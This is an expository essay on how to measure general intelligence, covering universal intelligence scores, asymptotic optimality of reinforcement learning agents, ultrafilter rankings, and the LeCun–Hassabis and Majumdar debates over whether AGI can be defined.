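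The AIQ test provides some evidence that an agent can score well even when its prior doesn't match the machine used to score it. The test's reference machine is BF, but MC-AIXI predicts with context trees, which estimate what will happen next from the last few events, rather than with BF programs. It still scored highest in the longest runs. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and MC-AIXI's result was far from that worst case. It was a favourable case, though, because Legg and Veness had looked for the settings that suited each agent best.

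### The same agents on several machines

None of these studies ran the same agents on several independently designed reference machines and compared the rankings. Vadinský came closest, with four versions of BF. Legg and Veness wrote that researchers would need to test further machines, and suggested adapting the machine behind the C-test. That machine stores symbols in three registers instead of on a tape, and would need only extra instructions for reading actions and writing rewards.

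An experimenter could compare BF with that machine and with two others that Legg and Veness mention as contrasts. A language like Lisp allows short programs for environments built from lists, and one like Prolog allows them for environments with logical rules. The experimenter should choose the languages before running any agents, and give every machine the same actions and observations so that only the weights differ. Each agent would need equal tuning effort on each machine, since settings that suit one machine may fail on another. The experimenter should also draw several samples of programs from each machine to find out how often the ranking changes by chance.

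The agents should have different strengths. For example, one could have a long memory but look only one step ahead, while another plans far ahead but remembers little. If every agent is an improved version of the last, they will rank in the same order on almost any machine, and the experiment will show very little about how much the choice of machine matters.

The scores would almost certainly differ between machines, because even filtering the BF programs changed them by several points. The ranking of the agents matters more. If it stayed the same on every machine, even for agents with different strengths, that would support Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice has only minor effects. The languages could still share a bias, since people designed all of them for their own use.

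If only agents with nearly equal scores changed places when the machine changed, the measure could distinguish strong agents from weak ones but couldn't reliably rank agents of similar ability. Researchers could then report the range of each agent's scores across the machines and call one agent more intelligent than another only when it scored higher on every machine. If agents with very different scores changed places, Hibbard's objection would apply to machines that people might actually choose, and a ranking on one machine would be a poor guide to the ranking on another.

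## Whether a measure can avoid weighting tasks

If researchers could compare agents without weighting the environments at all, nobody would need to agree on a reference machine.

### Better in every environment

The most cautious rule is to call one agent better than another only if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. The better agent would then score higher on every reference machine, so the ranking wouldn't depend on the weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent is better in this sense. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is, even one that does nothing, so Pareto optimality is no reason to favour AIXI.

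Their proof builds a special environment for each rival. Suppose a learner earns more in some environment than an agent that always presses the left button. The two must then act differently at some point. Say they both press left twice and get no reward, and then the learner presses right while the other agent presses left again. Now consider an environment that also gives no reward for the first two presses. If the third press is left, it gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and if the third press is right, it gives 0 forever. The always-left agent earns far more here, so the learner does not match or beat it in every environment.

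The same construction works for any two agents that behave differently. The environment replays the history up to their first disagreement and then rewards the choice of whichever agent we want to favour. It stores only a finite history and one action, so a computer can run it even if neither agent is computable. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". They are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

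This rule is neutral, but it ranks no agents when all computable environments are included, so it can't support Legg and Hutter's ranking of their example agents. It can rank some agents over a short list of environments, but somebody has to choose that list.

### The worst case

If we instead judged each agent by the environment in which it does worst, every agent would score 0, because one computable environment gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. AIXI would score the same as an agent that chooses its actions by flipping a coin.

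It seems unfair to penalise an agent for an environment where no agent could do better, so regret measures the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy for that environment would have earned. But every agent has high regret in some environment. For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and a ten-press code. The right code brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and any other sequence brings 0 forever. There are 1,024 possible codes, and the agent gets no clues while entering one, so there is at least one code that it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of entering. If that is the right code, the agent's expected long-run reward is less than 0.1% of what someone who knew the code would get. Longer codes can make this percentage arbitrarily small, so all agents tie again on worst-case regret.

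*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that "traps" like this one can make it impossible for regret to grow more slowly than time, even with finitely many possible environments. Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that no traps exist or by letting the agent start again after each episode. The paper instead lets the agent ask an adviser for help. These are reasonable ways to study learning, but they either remove environments from the test or give the agent outside help.

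### Success in the long run

An agent's early mistakes may reflect its starting assumptions more than its ability to learn, so perhaps we should ask only whether it eventually does as well as possible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this test. At each step t, we take the discounted reward that the best policy could still earn from the agent's current position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract what the agent can expect to earn. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

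gap(t) → 0 as t grows.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap goes to zero:

[gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(t)] / t → 0.

If chance is involved, this must happen with probability 1.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. An agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These pulls become rarer over time, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the agent's average gap goes to zero. But the gap jumps up again at every bad pull, however late, so the agent fails the strong test.

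Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can pass the strong test in all computable environments, at least if a computer can calculate how the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose that in one environment "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. An agent that passes must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run loses reward. Suppose that a second environment is identical up to that point, but a long enough run of "down" then unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never completes that run, so it keeps getting at most 1/2, although always choosing "down" would have a value of at least 3/4, even after discounting.

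Leike and Hutter therefore listed the strong form as impossible, but Leike later stressed that the proof covers only agents that don't randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomising agent, Inq, that passes the strong test in every computable environment, provided that the distance it looks ahead doesn't keep growing over time. Inq is more likely to explore when exploring is expected to yield more information. Its chance of exploring shrinks towards zero, but it never stops exploring for good. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can expect to do so about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million, and the expected total grows without limit.

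### Why AIXI fails and some explorers pass

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would pass at least the weak test. Orseau disproved this by identifying a "good enough effect", in which AIXI can stop exploring while a better option is still to come. In the environments Orseau constructed, the gap eventually stays at 1/2.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous one's. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so some exploration is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and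 gets 0, the agent's probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt now has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the first action from then on and never finds out if the second starts giving 1 at step 150.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp avoids this by exploring even when it doesn't expect exploration to increase its reward. Whenever it could learn more than a certain amount, it spends a whole effective horizon doing whatever it expects to learn most from. Otherwise it maximises its expected reward, as AIXI does. The threshold for exploring falls over time, so BayesExp doesn't permanently rely on what it already knows. Exploration also takes up a shrinking share of its time, because the information it can gain is finite. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp passes the weak test whatever the reference machine, although a bad machine can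 delay its success. The proof requires the agent's horizon to grow more slowly than its age, because otherwise each burst of exploration would take up a substantial part of its life so far.

Thompson sampling is another way to explore. The agent picks an environment at random, giving each the probability it currently assigns to it, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected gap goes to zero in every computable environment. Roughly, if the agent picks an environment in which it would earn more than it really does, the low rewards reduce that environment's probability. If it picks one whose best policy also works well in the real environment, the rewards reduce the probability of environments in which that policy would earn less. Thompson sampling fails the strong test, and Leike and colleagues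 left open whether it passes the weak one. Their result allows serious mistakes to continue as long as they become less and less likely, whereas the weak test allows them as long as they take up a share of the time that shrinks to zero.

These results come closer to neutrality than anything based on a weighted score, because whether BayesExp passes doesn't depend on which reference machine we use. But the test only has two outcomes, pass or fail, and no deterministic computer program can pass even the weak version. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program would choose. The test therefore can't distinguish a good deterministic learner from a program that always does the same thing.

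### Traps and short lives

The test compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. Once an agent has walked into an inescapable trap, it does as well as any policy could from there, so the gap between it and the best policy is 0. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable when some mistakes are permanent.

A worse problem, proved in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 paper, is that passing the test requires reckless exploration. Suppose an agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times. In some computable environment that matches everything it has seen, one more attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. To pass in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying everything. If one course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving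 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that passes the strong test will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. Their theorem assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, but the conclusion applies to Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling without this assumption.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although he might have missed a great benefit. Most people would call that sensible, but an agent that never jumps fails the test. Cohen and colleagues also think it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as the mentor would. This goal is safer, but it makes success depend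 on who the mentor is.

Long-run success also doesn't measure how well an agent performs in any finite time. An agent could act at random for its first trillion steps, then switch to BayesExp and still pass the weak test. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that we can't simply set a deadline, because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment.

Leike and colleagues describe a case in which the better agent depends on how long it runs. There are 1,001 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts later rewards at an ordinary rate keeps pulling the first lever and loses 0.01 a step compared with the best lever. Thompson sampling, if it picks a new possibility at every step, tries about 500 bad levers before it finds the best one. After 1,000 steps, the Bayesian agent has lost 10 points and Thompson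 sampling about 500. Their losses are equal after about 50,000 steps, and from then on Thompson sampling is ahead. A test of long-run success therefore favours Thompson sampling, even for a machine that will run for only 1,000 steps.

### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander proposes comparing agents by an election instead of adding up their rewards. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie. Alexander objected that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits determine almost all of the universal intelligence score, although the exact figure depends on the reference machine.

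Elections have their own problems. Suppose three agents earn these rewards in three environments:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose A beats B in two environments out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A majority vote then can't rank them. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises this difficulty. If a voting method for finitely many voters and at least three candidates respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, then one voter always gets their way. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that infinitely many voters can avoid this dictatorship if the method uses an ultrafilter.

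An ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs, meaning sets of voters that win whenever they agree. If we number the environments 0, 1, 2 and so on, the blocs have to follow these rules:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or all the remaining environments form a winning bloc.

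An ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning bloc by itself. The rules for ultrafilters prevent cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the two blocs overlap. That overlap is itself a winning bloc, so A beats C overall.

Suppose A earns more than B in every even-numbered environment and less in every odd-numbered one. Either the even numbers or the odd numbers must form a winning bloc, but the rules don't determine which. Some free ultrafilters put A ahead and others put B ahead, so choosing an ultrafilter is as arbitrary as choosing a reference machine. It is also harder to do openly, because anyone can publish the code for a reference machine, but logicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter.

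Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can rank agents differently, and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence. He sees the ultrafilter as a convenient way to combine many arbitrary choices, such as how much to discount later rewards, into one. This helps with proving theorems, his main aim. But it doesn't remove the weights, because an ultrafilter in effect gives every set of environments a weight of 1 if it is a winning bloc and 0 if it isn't.

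Those weights replace the bias towards simple environments with an extreme bias towards complex ones. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can be a winning bloc. If each environment appears only once on the list, then even all the environments with a complexity of up to a trillion bits have no effect on the result. An agent could therefore do worse than its rival on every task that anyone will ever set and still be ranked above it.

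The method may not reward generality either. Alexander considers an agent that copies agent A if its first observation is an even number and agent B if it is odd. He proves that this combined agent always ties with A or with B. Suppose A does very well after an even first observation and fails after an odd one, while B does the opposite. The combined agent then does very well in both cases, yet it ranks no higher than one of the two specialists.

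### Reporting several scores

An examiner could instead keep the weights but publish each agent's scores under several task distributions. Including every universal prior would be useless, because some priors put nearly all their weight on an environment that always gives a reward of 0, and others on one that always gives 1. Every agent's scores would therefore range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Comparing agents one prior at a time wouldn't help either, because an agent that scored higher under every prior would have to do at least as well in every environment, and Leike and Hutter's buddy environments rule that out.

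A short list of distributions can rank some agents. Suppose an examiner uses one distribution based on BF programs, one based on Lisp programs and one made up of tasks that people do at work:

| Agent | BF | Lisp | Work | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

A scores 0.1 higher than B under each of the three distributions, even though their score ranges overlap. The examiner should therefore publish the separate scores, because the ranges alone don't show this. A also scores higher under every mixture of the distributions, so people who disagree about how much BF, Lisp and work should count can still agree that A is ahead of B.

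They can't agree about A and C in the same way, because C is better on the BF programs and A is better on the other two distributions. If the three distributions count equally, A leads by 0.70 to 0.60. If BF counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, C leads by 0.635 to 0.56. C also wins if we compare only their lowest scores. To turn the three scores into one number, we have to decide how much each distribution matters, which brings back the original dispute.

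Adding a fourth distribution could make A and B impossible to rank, but it couldn't put B ahead, because A would still lead on the first three. A longer list therefore tends to leave fewer rankings, but makes those that remain more convincing. The ranking of A above B holds only for the listed distributions and mixtures of them. If none of the three includes much interaction with other agents, B could still be better in social environments.

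## Whether humans or any finite system can be called general

On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which computers play far better than we do because searching through possible moves takes more memory than our brains have.

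Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on very broad data) to be approximate Turing machines that meet this standard. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

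LeCun and Hassabis agree that finite systems specialise, but they disagree about whether what such a system could learn is enough to make it general.

### Counting what an eye could learn

LeCun had made a more mathematical case in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to answer a yes-or-no question about every pattern, such as whether it shows a face. With 2 fibres there are 4 patterns, and 16 possible functions that assign a yes or no to each. With 10 fibres there are 1,024 patterns and about 10^308 functions. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (LeCun gives the number of patterns as the number of functions, but the correct figure is larger and strengthens his argument.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of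 these functions, so LeCun calls humans "ridiculously specialized".

The same is true of every physical system. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible states, so it can compute at most 2^b different functions, one for each starting state. To be able to compute every function of a million fibres, it would need at least 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People, thermostats and any future AI can all compute only a negligible fraction of these functions. This rules out a completely general system, but it can't show that humans are more specialised than anything else.

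LeCun's other example is more informative, because it concerns one task that a different learner might handle. In it, a baby's optic nerve is cut and the fibres are reconnected in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun argues that the child would never see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex mainly connect to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in a scene would now arrive far apart. A learner with no assumptions about which fibres belong together would find the scrambled signals no harder than normal ones. However, it would probably learn to see from normal signals more slowly than we do, because it would have to discover the arrangement of fibres that our brains have built in.

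Human vision's dependence on the order of the optic nerve's fibres is a good example of an inductive bias, but it would barely affect a universal intelligence score on an ordinary reference machine. A million fibres can be in about 2^18,500,000 different orders, so specifying a typical one takes about 18.5 million bits, and a world with the fibres scrambled in that order has a tiny weight. The combined weight of all the scrambled worlds is larger, but if the instruction to reorder the fibres takes 30 bits, together they still count for only about a billionth as much as the unscrambled world, and an agent could fail in all of them and lose almost none of its score. Human vision would count for much less on a reference machine built to favour scrambled worlds.

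### The case that humans are specialised

LeCun and three co-authors have since developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, such as planning, walking and recognising objects. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do.

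On their account, evolution made us good at surviving in the physical world, so we find walking easy and chess hard. The reverse is true for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. On the same account, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards but not objectively, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

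The chess example shows that humans are not the best at chess, but not how general they are, because the program that beats Carlsen can't learn plumbing. Stronger evidence against human generality would be a wide range of tasks that people learn badly and some other system learns well. The experiment in which 20 people did no better than Q-learning in small, random environments is evidence of this kind, but it is weak because the study was so small.

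The online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar argument using random programs, suggesting that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of complicated, randomly chosen Turing machines and would therefore probably score very low on the intelligence scale associated with AIXI. One reader replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict such machines. If so, they lower the scores of all finite systems and don't put humans behind the others. The reader also pointed out that people have learned hundreds or thousands of specialised skills, such as chemical engineering, that evolution never produced directly.

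### Dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no finite system could be truly general. If a system divides 100 units of energy equally among ten tasks, each task gets 10 units. With a million tasks, each gets 0.0001, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, each share approaches zero. A system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks will do better at those. They conclude that a definition of AGI that covers everything computable is not feasible.

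The energy argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though its proponents present it as another way of stating the theorem. It depends on the assumption that each task needs its own share of a fixed supply of energy. The theorem concerns an average in which all problems count equally, and it applies even to learners with unlimited energy.

A system often doesn't need to spend energy on each task separately. A child who learns to add in columns can then do infinitely many sums without having spent energy on each one in advance. Even when tasks have nothing in common, a system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, so that every task gets some. It could also wait until a task comes up before learning it.

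The energy argument better supports the claim that specialists will beat generalists at their own speciality. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, an AI system built to predict protein shapes, and "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will match a specialist at either task. They make an exception for an AI that develops specialised parts for different tasks. But this exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any generalist that matches the specialists as a collection of specialists.

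How much effort generality takes is an empirical question. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with an imaginary system that has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored out of 100, and whose power is the product of the three scores. If scores of (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, the specialist is more powerful, with 2,500 against the generalist's 1,000. But if the same effort could produce (15, 15, 15), the generalist would be more powerful, with 3,375.

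### Is Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible?

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they list well-known definitions that fail at least one of these criteria. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats a human standard as general. They label Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible" because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment.

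Legg and Hutter's formula gives a graded score, so an agent can score well without succeeding everywhere. Suppose a thousand environments carry 99% of the total weight. An agent that earns 0.9 in each of them, and nothing in the infinitely many others, scores about 89% of the total weight. If there are finitely many possible observations, a finite table of AIXI's actions could come as close to AIXI's score as we like, because sufficiently late rewards add almost nothing.

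Nobody could compute such a table, and it would soon become too large to store, so limited resources restrict how high a real machine can score. The measure can still be useful if no machine gets a perfect score. Goldfeder and colleagues' requirement that people be able to assess progress is a better objection, because nobody can calculate the score exactly.

### Measuring how fast a system adapts

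Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, instead of testing it on a growing list of skills.

They consider SAI feasible because the system only has to adapt to a task, not master every task beforehand. But the general intelligence Hassabis describes is also an ability to learn, so the same reply answers the energy argument against it. The two still differ in scope, since SAI covers only tasks that humans can do or that are useful, while Hassabis refers to anything computable.

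A measure of learning speed also needs weights for its tasks. Suppose system A learns chess in 2 hours and surgery in 200, while system B needs 50 hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of 50 hours against 101. If chess counts for 90%, A is faster, with an average of about 22 hours. For tasks beyond human ability, the weights would depend on what counts as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined usefulness, and they leave that to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The definition matters a great deal for a measure, because different definitions could put different systems first.

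### What "anything computable" leaves out

Hassabis's argument from Turing machines combines a claim about computing with a claim about learning. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out any computer program by hand. But any home computer could run the same programs if it had enough memory, and it learns nothing until someone installs software that can learn. The ability to run any program is therefore too common to explain what is special about brains.

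The claim about learning is stronger, but it can't be literally true of a learner that is a computer program. Hilary Putnam argued that for every such learner there is a computable sequence it never learns to predict, however much time, memory and data it has. So if brains are Turing machines, as Hassabis suggests, they can't learn everything computable in this sense. He might mean only that someone could teach a brain any computable procedure step by step, which is more plausible but leaves the hardest part of learning to the teacher.

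Two systems that can both eventually learn something may take very different amounts of time to do it. Suppose a lock opens with a 100-bit code. A machine that tries a billion codes a second is certain to open the lock eventually, but it could take 40 trillion years. A system that spotted a pattern in the code might open it in a minute. Both can learn the code in principle, but people who ask how intelligent a system is usually want to know about this difference in speed.

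Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar reply to Hassabis. They don't think it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program given enough time and memory. Even if they are, our limited memory, time and attention let us handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. They are right that these limits matter, but every finite system can handle only a small fraction of possible problems, so this doesn't show which systems can handle more problems or more useful ones.

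*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the much stronger claim that AGI is impossible. It rejects two arguments that machines must be capable of AGI in principle. One relies on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, and the other on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Neither result guarantees that anyone will find the right network or program, so neither shows that AGI is coming. But the weakness of these arguments doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

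### Majumdar's relativity theorem

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A system then counts as AGI if it meets nine conditions, including learning from experience, using tools and coping with small changes to its tasks. The most important condition here is breadth:

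P(performance on τ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from the distribution μ.

Here θ is the minimum score that counts as success, and δ is the largest share of tasks the system may fail. If θ is 0.5 and δ is 5%, for example, the system must score at least 0.5 on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how often they occur.

By Majumdar's relativity theorem, the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof needs only two tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translation and 0.2 at plumbing advice, and success requires 0.5. It meets the breadth condition if all the tasks are translation, but not if they are all plumbing. Majumdar treats this as settling all nine conditions. Failing one condition is enough to disqualify the system on plumbing, but to count as AGI on translation it would also have to meet the other eight, for example by improving with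 practice. This gap is easy to repair by choosing an example system that does meet them.

The theorem correctly shows that the choice of distribution can change the verdict, but it doesn't show that two sensible distributions would give different verdicts. Majumdar also says that no definition of AGI based on a performance threshold can be independent of the distribution, but another of Majumdar's theorems implies an exception. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. A system that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three tasks therefore averages at least 0.6 whatever the weights, so it always passes a threshold of 0.5. Someone still has to choose the tasks, but not their weights.

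### How large a change breaks the definition

Majumdar's fragility theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. The proof takes a task the system fails and gives it some extra weight, η:

μ′ = (1 − η) × μ + η × (the task it fails).

The system now fails at least a fraction η of the time. If η is larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates, the system no longer meets the breadth condition. The theorem therefore requires a change larger than δ.

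Suppose the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system currently fails none of the tasks that come up. If 3% of the weight moves to a task it can't do, it fails 3% of the time and still qualifies. Only a change of more than 5% can disqualify it. For a system that already fails 4% of the time, a change of just over 1% would be enough. Arbitrarily small changes can disqualify only a system that is already exactly at the limit. Small changes are common in practice, and a system well below the limit will still qualify after them.

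Majumdar makes a similar slip in a theorem about robustness, claiming that a system fails the robustness condition if any change to the tasks, such as rewording the instructions, makes its performance noticeably worse. But the condition allows a certain share of failures. If that share is 5% and rewording harms performance on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition.

Majumdar then argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI, and that an AI therefore can't reliably certify itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. However, Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's definition gives each system a fixed budget of time and computation. If the list of tasks is also finite, an examiner could in principle run the system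 on all of them. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular system passes.

### What the breadth of current models is evidence for

Majumdar interprets the success of language models as strong performance on the prompts, benchmarks and uses that people have given them. This seems right, and it can still justify predictions about new tasks. One of Majumdar's own results limits the expected gap between a system's average score on n tasks it has practised and its score on new tasks from the same distribution:

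expected gap ≤ √(2I / n).

Here I is how much the trained system reveals about which tasks it practised, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. If I is 50 and the system practised 10,000 tasks, the expected gap is at most 0.1. A smaller I lowers this limit, so good results on the practised tasks become a more reliable sign that the system will do well on new ones. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that such results are unreliable when I is small. For a large language model, which can memorise much of its training data, I may be so large that the bound is useless, so testing the model on new tasks is more informative.

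In 2026, The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, considered models strong at code and mathematics and increasingly general in their reasoning. Vinyals said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience. In January, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that we were already starting to move past human-level AGI. They had much the same models in mind, so part of their disagreement is probably about what AGI requires.

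Philosophers disagree for similar reasons. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes the objection that a generally intelligent system must set and pursue its own goals. The people it responds to admit that language models don't form independent goals, but don't think this disqualifies them. More test results can't settle this dispute, because a model could do well on every task people give it without setting its own goals.

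*Why machines will still not rule the world* accepts that benchmark scores have risen with each generation of models, but argues that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine those scores as evidence of general ability. Flawed tests are a good reason to doubt particular scores, since a model may, for example, have seen the questions during training. But success on new and varied tasks is evidence that a model will do well on others like them, because the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Many involve language, the same physical world and other people's wishes.

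That evidence doesn't extend to all possible tasks. If all tasks count equally, every learner does equally well on average, so no test result could put one model ahead. Researchers could explore the large range between those two extremes with a version of LeCun's scrambled eye. They could take tasks that people and models both do well, replace every symbol with another according to a fixed random list, and measure how quickly each group's performance recovers.
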